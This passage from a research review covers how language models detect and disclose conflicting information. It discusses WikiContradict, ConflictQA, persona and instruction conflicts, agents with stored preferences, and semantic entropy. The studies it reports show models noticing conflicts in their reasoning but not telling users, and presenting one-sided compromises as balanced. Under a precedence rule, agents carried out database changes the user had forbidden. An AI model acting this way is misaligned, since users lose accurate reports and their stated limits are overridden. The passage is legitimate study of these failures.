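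Human judges marked the answers of five models to 48 of the questions. A correct answer had to give both versions, make clear that they conflicted and not favour either. Without a warning, the best model, Llama-3-70B, did this 10.4% of the time, which rose to 43.8% when the prompt included an instruction to consider conflicting information. Almost all the improvement was on explicit conflicts, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%, compared with a rise from 5.9% to 17.6% on implicit ones. GPT-4 improved only from 6.3% to 10.4% overall.

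When asked simply whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found the contradiction and gave a reasonable explanation in about 88% of cases. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to remove the conflicts and asked again, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the edited pairs as free of conflict. It wrongly flagged the other 56% or so and made up reasons why they disagreed.

Newer models disclose conflicts more often. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions about climate and health. They also used real conflicts, drawn from fact-checking datasets where some evidence supports a claim and some refutes it. For example, one source might attribute 0.45°C of warming to greenhouse gases and another 0.8°C. Each question came with between five and six passages on average, and an answer could contain several pairs of conflicting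 claims.

The default prompt asked the model to answer from the passages. The conflict-aware prompt also asked it to identify any conflicts. The table gives the average share of conflicting pairs that the models' answers presented as conflicting:

| Model | Default prompt | Conflict-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5% | 70.9% |
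| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 65.4% |

The warning helped every model, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. It did not make them much less precise. With the default prompt, 80% to 86% of the conflicts they reported were real, compared with 77% to 87% with the warning. The warning helped least on questions where only some of the answers conflicted, raising the average across the eight models from 46.0% to 53.3%.

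These scores are much higher than those in *WikiContradict*, but they are not directly comparable. Hou and colleagues required an answer that showed no preference, and used human judges. Nachshoni and colleagues scored each pair of claims separately and used another language model as the judge. Its scores correlated with a human judge's, though not perfectly. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since Nachshoni and colleagues tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

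Nachshoni and colleagues also examined 160 answers to the default prompt and found mistakes in half of them. The most common mistake, at 42%, was to choose one answer and leave out the other. In 17%, the model merged the answers into a vaguer one, for example by averaging two numbers. In 13%, it invented information that seemed to reconcile them. Such an answer may mislead a user more than a single figure would, because it seems to reflect all the evidence.

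Warning models about conflicts can slightly reduce the quality of their answers when there are none. On questions without conflicts, the warning lowered the four tested models' F1 scores by up to 5.5 points. Nachshoni and colleagues did not report how often the models announced a conflict on these questions, so the warning's effect on the false-flag rate is unknown.

### Text against a structured source

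Some systems retrieve facts from documents and from a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as triples, such as "Richard Nixon – place of death – New York City". *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictQA, a benchmark in which the text and the graph disagree.

The researchers started with questions that had verified answers and collected triples and text that supported those answers. GPT-4o then made up plausible wrong answers. The researchers planted a false triple by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. For a false text, they had GPT-4o write a Wikipedia-style passage based on the false triple. Only one of the two sources was false at a time.

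Every prompt warned that the triples and texts might conflict. The table shows how often six of the twelve models gave exactly the right answer to 802 questions that either source could answer alone:

| Model | No conflict | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
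| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.3% | 33.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

False triples hurt the performance of every model in the table more than false text did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models rely more on triples because they are short and explicit. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped eleven of the twelve models when the triples were false, but made some weaker models worse when the text was false. In their reasoning, these models often favoured the text because it was more detailed, although a false passage can be as detailed as a true one.

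The models needed both sources to answer another 430 questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 58.1% to 33.7% when the researchers added false triples, and from 82.8% to 55.6% when they added false text.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-stage method in which the model first lists every possible answer with an explanation, then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. On the 802 questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the triples were false, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false.

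ConflictQA measures whether a model resolves a conflict correctly, not whether it notices or discloses it, so a low score doesn't prove that the model missed the conflict. In one example, a false text gave Los Angeles as the place where Nixon died, while the triple correctly gave New York City. GPT-4o answered with both cities. Exact matching counts this as a failure, although a user who saw both would know there was something to check. Nothing in the supplied evidence shows which city is right, so the model can only choose correctly from memory or by luck.

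### From the answer to the cause

By planting conflicts in the input, researchers can measure how often a model discloses them under set conditions and which changes to the input affect that rate. These experiments do not measure how often users will encounter conflicts, because the researchers decide how many to plant. Estimates from real material depend on what researchers count. Kurfalı cites a 2025 estimate by Semnani and colleagues that about 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict other information there. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* reports explicit contradictions for 57.2% of 1,814 real questions, each with nearly ten passages from the web.

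When an answer leaves out a conflict, the model may have missed it, or noticed it and not reported it. Changing the prompt gives some evidence of which happened. GPT-4 could identify most of the contradictions in *WikiContradict* when asked about them directly, but it rarely reported them when answering a question. GPT-5.2 gave both names far more often when it was allowed to write more than a name. In these cases, at least part of the problem was that the models did not report conflicts they were able to notice.

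Kurfalı gives three possible explanations for the rest. The model may never register the conflict, it may register it early and lose it before answering, or it may keep track of it but its answer may depend on something else, such as repetition or position. All three can produce the same one-name answer, so Kurfalı proposes looking for signs of the conflict in the model's internal activity.

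## Conflicts that models notice but do not report

Researchers distinguish a failure to notice a conflict from a failure to disclose it by looking for signs that the model recognises the conflict, then checking what the user can learn about it from the answer.

One way to test whether a model noticed a conflict is to ask it directly whether the material contains one. A correct reply shows that the model can recognise the conflict, but not that it did so while writing its original answer. Studies of tax answers make a similar comparison between solving a case and checking its facts. The other way is to read the reasoning trace that came with the original answer. The trace is more direct evidence, although researchers dispute how faithfully traces reflect the way a model reaches its answers.

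### False documents about facts the models know

Luo and colleagues used reasoning traces to study five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, an advanced multiple-choice test. For 142 of them, a language model judged that at least one wrong answer could pass for a credible claim. All five models reliably answered 86 of these correctly.

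For each question, a language model wrote a confident passage supporting the most believable wrong answer, then rewrote it as a casual social-media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal research paper. The researchers used the same process to produce true documents from the correct answers, so they could compare the models' responses to true and false documents.

In one question, an 18-year-old has a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right next step is to drain the fluid around his heart. The false documents recommend draining the space around his lungs instead.

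**Multiple-choice questions.** In a preliminary experiment, the models read a false document, then answered a multiple-choice question about it and had to justify their choice in two to four sentences. The questions were a sample of the MMLU-Pro questions and some items from two older datasets. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then checked whether the model mentioned, in its justification or reasoning trace, that the document's central claim conflicted with the model's knowledge.

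The models flagged a conflict in about a third of their justifications, although every prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. The models followed false documents most often on psychology questions, where they also flagged the fewest conflicts.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so a user who saw only the justification would often miss the warning. Claude, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. A reasoning trace that does not mention a conflict is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it.

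Luo and colleagues found that the most common failure was silent adoption, where a model follows the false document without flagging the conflict. They describe this as a failure to register the conflict at all, but they classified the cases from the justifications alone. Three of the models often mentioned conflicts only in their reasoning, so in some cases of silent adoption the model probably noticed the conflict but didn't tell the user.

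Flagged adoption, where the model points out the conflict but still gives the false document's answer, was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. However, all five models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they flagged the conflict. This doesn't prove that flagging helps a model keep the correct answer, because an obviously false document may be easier both to flag and to reject.

In the main experiment, the models had to use the documents in a realistic task. For the stab wound, the low-stakes request was to help expand personal study notes, and the high-stakes request was to help update an emergency department's treatment protocol, which staff would rely on as vetted advice.

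The researchers expected a careful model to refuse more often and flag more conflicts when the stakes were higher, the document looked more authoritative, or the topic was health rather than economics. GPT-5.4 and Qwen came closest to this pattern, but no model followed it fully.

Higher stakes made little difference to how often the models flagged the false claim. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 became less willing to do the task as the stakes rose. The other three were about as willing to help with an official document as with private notes.

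When given false health documents, Claude refused high-stakes tasks more often than any other model. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often than the others. Both models behaved in much the same way on the other subjects.

Users can also learn about a conflict from a model's refusal. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found that about 60% were due to concerns about clinical accuracy. Only nine gave the user no output. When the models suggested an alternative, they offered to draft a corrected version, listed several options or supplied revised text.

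The document's format mattered mainly for Claude, which became less willing to do the task as the documents became more formal. The models' answers also made it less clear which claims came from the document and which from the model's own knowledge when the documents were more formal.

The plausibility of the false claim had a larger effect. All five models rated the encyclopedia-style articles from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). In high-stakes tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible articles but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Every model showed this decline. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the most believable errors, which they were least likely to catch themselves.

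Part of this decline may occur because models fail to notice the conflict. A model that rates a false article as established fact may not connect it with the correct answer it gave without the article. But a high rating does not prove that the model missed the conflict, because models sometimes rated an article as fully plausible and then flagged a conflict when they had to use it. The models under test also rated the articles themselves, without subject experts, so the ratings may not show which articles would fool a doctor.

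### Incompatible instructions

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize conflicts between instructions, rather than between facts, by asking them directly. They gave each model two opposing personas, such as a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider, with no rule about which should take priority. The model then received either an ordinary question, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, or a question about whether the two personas were compatible.

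The study covered eight pairs of personas, with 20 ordinary tasks for each, and five small to mid-sized models:

| What the response did | When asked about compatibility | During ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the personas were incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned a tension only | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned no tension | 4% | 50% |

The models mentioned the conflict in some form in 96% of responses to the direct question and in half of responses to ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap between the two rates, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict without being asked directly.

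The 96% figure includes responses that raised the possibility of a contradiction only to dismiss it. Only a third of the responses to the direct question stated that the model could not fully satisfy both personas.

In ordinary tasks, 45% of answers took one persona's side and 30% offered a compromise. The compromises often favoured one side, so a user could receive one-sided advice that looked balanced. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

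*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with more concrete instructions. One prompt asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later required at least ten. When asked whether instructions like these conflicted, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. But when the models had to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning the conflicts 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45% of cases, usually by asking which instruction to follow.

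### Agents that act on conflicting information

Failing to disclose a conflict can matter more when an AI system acts as well as answers questions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* tests agents whose stored user preferences conflict with their standard procedures. In one of its 52 scenarios, the stored preferences show that the user deploys software to an old server, while the procedures require a new one. The user then asks the agent to start the deployment.

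In 1,383 runs on three open-weight models, the agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask the user what to do in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. They acted by calling a software tool in 887 runs, and in 98.8% of those they wrote no text.

These figures measure only whether the agents disclosed the conflict. The experiment included no direct question about the conflict and no analysis of reasoning traces, so it does not show how many conflicts the agents noticed. The recorded output also appears to end with the tool call, so an agent might have mentioned the conflict in a later message.

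In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with tools that sometimes returned false results. For example, a program would return the wrong answer to a calculation, or a web search would name a former German chancellor as the current one. The researchers then looked at runs where the model gave the false result as its final answer.

For two Qwen models, they could compare the full reasoning trace with the answer from the same run:

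| Model and tool | Runs that gave the false result | Trace mentioned a conflict | Answer warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think, calculation | 173 | 96.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, calculation | 355 | 87.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, web search | 670 | 59.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, web search | 731 | 49.9% | 0.1% |

In the smaller model's calculation runs, 73% of the traces contained the correct number. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that passed on a false search result or calculation included a warning. Muse Glimmer-30B wrote most of these warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

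The results leave out runs where the model rejected the false result, so they do not measure how often a model stays silent after noticing a conflict. The larger Qwen model, for example, gave the false result in only 19.2% of its calculation runs. Mentions were much rarer in the GPT-5.4 models' reasoning, at 4% to 15%, but the researchers had only summaries of that reasoning.

### Other explanations for the gap

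A gap between recognition and disclosure could also come from the way a study works. The five studies had different controls:

| Study | Test of recognition | Comparison without a conflict | Instruction to report conflicts | Human check of conflict labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Reasoning trace | True documents | Not tested | None reported |
| Lee and colleagues | Direct question | No compatible personas | Not tested | None reported |
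| *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* | None | None | Not tested | None reported |
| He and colleagues | Direct question | Conflict-free instructions | Tested | 400 responses, 98% agreement |
| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning trace | Correct tool results, but not for conflict mentions | Tested, but no warning rates reported | 403 traces, 87.8% agreement with the consensus |

Output format explains many of the unreported conflicts in the study of stored preferences, because a tool call without text cannot include a warning. But 70% of the 506 runs that did produce text also disclosed no conflict, although some of those tasks called for a very short reply or a fixed data format.

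Format is a weaker explanation for the other results. The multiple-choice experiment allowed two to four sentences of justification, which is enough to mention a conflict. The agents with unreliable tools had to give their final answer on the last line, but could write a warning before it. Lee and colleagues left room for long answers but told the models to reply in the first person as the assigned character, so a model might have had to step out of that role to discuss its conflicting instructions.

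**The lack of an instruction to report conflicts** explains a large part of the gap in *ConInstruct*. He and colleagues added a prompt that told the models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any. They tried it on instructions with one conflict and on instructions with none:

| Model | Conflicts not mentioned, without the prompt | Conflicts not mentioned, with the prompt | Conflict-free instructions wrongly queried, with the prompt |
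|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 4% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 16% | 22% |

Without the prompt, the models never questioned an instruction that had no conflict. With it, GPT-4o disclosed nearly every conflict, including ones it had previously left out, but also asked unnecessary questions about 40% of the instructions that had none. If one instruction in ten contained a conflict, only about a fifth of its questions would be justified.

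The other studies show less clearly how much an instruction would help. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt and leave open how much of the problem better prompting could solve. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to disclose conflicting evidence slightly reduced how often the models gave false results, but did not report whether the models warned users more often.

Telling a model which source to follow can even make it less likely to report a conflict. Among the agents with stored preferences, gpt-oss 20B stopped to ask the user in 11 runs when it had a rule that standard procedures always take precedence, compared with 31 runs without the rule. When the procedures required an action that the user had forbidden, such as changing a database without approval, it went ahead 90% of the time with the rule and 28% without it.

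**Asking a model directly about a conflict can lead it to report one even where none exists.** In the Wikipedia test, GPT-4 reported conflicts in more than half of the pairs that had none. Lee and colleagues did not ask their models about compatible personas, so the question, rather than real recognition, may explain some of the 96%.

He and colleagues did include conflict-free instructions. On their test, a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 66%. GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored well above that, so they could tell many real conflicts from conflict-free instructions. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, barely better than always answering "yes".

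Reasoning traces avoid this problem when the prompt does not mention a conflict. Luo and colleagues also found that models flagged far fewer conflicts in true documents than in false ones. They still flagged some in the true documents, possibly because the generated documents contained other mistakes.

**The judge may also make errors.** Luo and colleagues report no human check of their judge's conflict labels. Lee and colleagues compared several AI judges on which persona an answer favoured and how the answer handled the conflict, but not on whether it acknowledged the conflict. In both studies, the same judge scored both sides of the comparison, which should cancel out some of its errors. Some would remain if, for example, the judge were more likely to find a conflict in a long reasoning trace than in a short justification.

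The study of stored preferences used a list of words and phrases instead of an AI judge to detect disclosures. This method can miss a disclosure in unexpected wording, so the true share of silent runs may be lower than 89.0%.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the Qwen models' reasoning and their answers. When Yang and colleagues checked their judge against people on web-search traces, about one in six of its positive labels was wrong. At the same error rate, about 260 of the smaller model's 355 calculation traces would still mention a conflict, while none of the answers warned the user.

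## Comparing repeated answers to the same question

Asking a model the same question again may reveal a conflict that a single answer doesn't show. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model with no settled answer will tend to give different answers. Researchers therefore ask the question several times, group the answers by meaning and treat disagreement as a warning. This method needs no reference documents or access to the model's internals. Researchers have tried it on biographies and trivia, and also on tax answers to compare it with other checks.

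### What disagreement proves

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the current American vitamin D allowance for a 60-year-old. Six answers give 600 IU, three give 800 IU and one gives 400 IU. Only one of these figures can be right, so at least four of the ten answers are wrong.

The same reasoning works for any question whose groups of answers are mutually exclusive. At most one group is right, so if the largest group holds a share *m* of the answers, at least 1 − *m* of the answers are wrong. Here, *m* is 0.6, so at least 40% are wrong.

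This is only a minimum. If the true figure were 800 IU, seven answers would be wrong, and if it were 500 IU, all ten would be. When all ten answers agree, the minimum is zero, even if they all repeat an outdated figure of 400 IU.

The bound also fails if the groups are not mutually exclusive. "In 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" can both be true, so treating them as contradictory would overstate the number of errors.

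### Two early methods

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, used just two versions of each sentence. Their system checks a description written by a language model as follows:

1. A small program extracts a fact from a sentence, such as when someone was born.
2. The model that wrote the description gets the text up to that point and the fact with its last part left blank. It writes a new sentence to fill the gap.
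3. A language model compares the two sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and concludes with yes or no.
4. If the conclusion is yes, a language model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting information.

For example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. Its second sentence gave the year as 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both were wrong. The system repaired the sentence by removing the date and keeping the country. It can remove a doubtful claim, but it can't find the correct one.

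The researchers had four models describe 30 subjects three times each. The system got ChatGPT to contradict 17.7% of its own sentences. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. Readers of the descriptions would not have seen these contradictions, because the contradicting sentences were written only for the check.

In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false. Annotators could not settle 35.2% of its contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so the method can flag some claims that a document search would not settle.

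When ChatGPT checked its own pairs of sentences, it detected 83.2% of the contradictions, and 84.2% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions (an F1 of 83.7%). Vicuna-13B detected only 25.1% of the same contradictions. These detection rates don't cover mistakes that appear in both sentences of a pair, because the sentences then agree with each other.

When ChatGPT made the repairs, the system removed 89.5% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's descriptions and 76.3% of those in GPT-4's, with almost no loss of other information. Detecting the contradictions used about 79 times as much text as writing the description, and cost four cents per description at 2023 prices.

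*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared each sentence of an answer with 20 other complete answers to the same prompt. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 answers supports the sentence. The sentence's score is essentially the share of answers that do not support it.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested this method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human raters found mistakes in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT's precision, averaged over different detection rates, was 93.4%. Flagging sentences at random scored 73.0%, which is high because most of the sentences contained mistakes. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2% and random flagging 29.7%.

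Using four extra answers instead of 20 lowered the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages and the human ratings only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the extra answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86, so a good source was a better check than the model's other answers.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of disagreement comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might sometimes correctly name the protein form KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly name G12D.

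Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "600 IU" and "15 micrograms" belong together because they are the same dose. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 judged whether one answer entailed another.
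3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group. The full version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group, adjusts them for length and scales the totals so that all the groups sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses each group's share of the answers, which works even when a company does not release its model's probabilities.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is higher when the answers spread more evenly over more meanings.

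The formula is:

SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats. For the vitamin D answers, which split 6, 3 and 1, the discrete version gives:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten identical answers give −1 ln 1 = 0, whether they are right or wrong. Other splits show how the entropy differs from the minimum share of errors:

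| How ten answers split | Minimum share wrong | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 90% | 2.30 |

The minimum share of errors depends only on the largest group, while the entropy also reflects how the other answers split. The entropy is not a probability of error. A developer has to choose a threshold to use it as an alarm.

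Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and simple arithmetic. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687. The test counted every kind of wrong answer, including consistent mistakes that semantic entropy is not meant to catch.

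Long answers need to be split into individual claims before they are checked, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

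Grouping by meaning can also cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation.

Producing ten answers also takes far more computation than producing one, which is one reason researchers have tried to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity instead.

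### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases, which they call self-consistent errors, in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer to a question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They classified the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

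They then tested several detectors on science and trivia questions answered by four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and question sets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
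| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The probes in the table are small classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled answers from the same question set. They did worse when trained on one set and tested on the other.

Semantic entropy scored poorly largely because the researchers selected errors whose answers all had the same meaning, so their entropy was necessarily at or near zero. Correct answers that vary a little in meaning then get higher entropy scores than the errors, so the detector can do worse than guessing.

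Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or became slightly more so. They therefore made up a growing share of all errors, and comparing repeated answers would miss them.

Common misconceptions are an especially hard case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. With five samples per question, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The AUROC was only 0.58.

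Comparing repeated answers is more complicated for models that reason before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Each model's parameters stay the same, so any difference between the two modes comes from the reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects, then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched.

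Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

Agreement remained a useful sign of a correct answer, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning, slightly lower than the 0.87 to 0.96 without it. Comparing a reasoning model's repeated answers can therefore still help to rank them by reliability, but wrong answers are more likely to agree with each other than they are without reasoning.

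How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer also depends on the questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is uncertain because students ran the tests separately and did not record the exact model versions. Ding also found that shuffling the order of multiple-choice options lowered the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement must have come from a preference for certain positions, such as option B.

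### Adding a second model

A second model may not make the mistakes that the first one repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They trained a probe on the second model's internal activity and combined its score with that of the original probe.

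This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models. In a separate comparison on one model's answers, adding a small second model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter model from a different family raised it to 0.879. The method needs access to the models' internals and labelled answers for training, so a user of a commercial chatbot could not apply it.

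*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the models' text. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning from each other and from other models' answers. If a model always gives the same answer but the others give different ones, the comparison between models signals uncertainty.

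Their method doesn't need more samples, since they took two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. Averaged over five small models, this gave a higher AUROC on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still only a little better than guessing, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

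*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation because it needs no repeated answers. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the check measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's words. The check is most informative when the first model is confident but wrong.

Comparing models works best when a question has a single right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, so a difference between them is weak evidence of an error. Comparison also misses mistakes that the models share. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for larger and more accurate models.

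That 60% and the 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, mostly from multiple-choice tests. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The 9.6% comes from open questions, includes those that Llama answered correctly, and counts only errors that Llama also made consistently. Even so, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that Ding's audit found confident errors recurring in models from different companies. Agreement between two companies' chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

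### When a model judges its own answer

Another way to get a second opinion from a model is to ask it to review its own answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts by defining a model as consistent if it judges its own answer to be correct. This definition is not enough, because a model that approved everything would get a perfect score.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes an answer and when it judges one. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer it. In another, it gives an example of something and lists the example's attributes, then judges whether the attributes fit. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a soccer field as clearly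 marked and strategically important, but later rejected its own description.

The study covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test, compared with 0.89 for producing a valid example and later accepting it.

To test whether consistent models are more reliable, the researchers used a collection of medical mistakes by AI systems that physicians had confirmed. They recorded how often each model repeated the mistakes linked to each medical concept. After adjusting for the models' scores on a standard medical exam, they found that more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. They estimated that a 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

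A possible reason is that a consistent model can apply the same faulty understanding twice. One test checked whether a model would give an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. The link with medical mistakes was much weaker when this test was left out. The behavior it tested resembles a common failure in triage, where a model gives broadly sound advice but omits the warning signs that should send a patient to hospital. If the model's criteria for good advice don't include those warnings, it will approve the answer when reviewing it.

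The evidence for this is limited. The link appears only when comparing different models, and there were just ten. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not reliably linked to more mistakes. A model could also score as more consistent because it tends to approve whatever it reads, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say their tests do not fully separate this tendency from consistency. The study therefore doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, but it gives a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone.

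### Asking related questions

A model can also give the same answer every time a question is repeated, but give answers to different questions that cannot all be true. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for these contradictions by asking about every pair in a set of people, works or places. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, its answers form a loop, and at least one is wrong. As with the three statements about warfarin and apixaban, comparing only two answers at a time would not reveal the contradiction.

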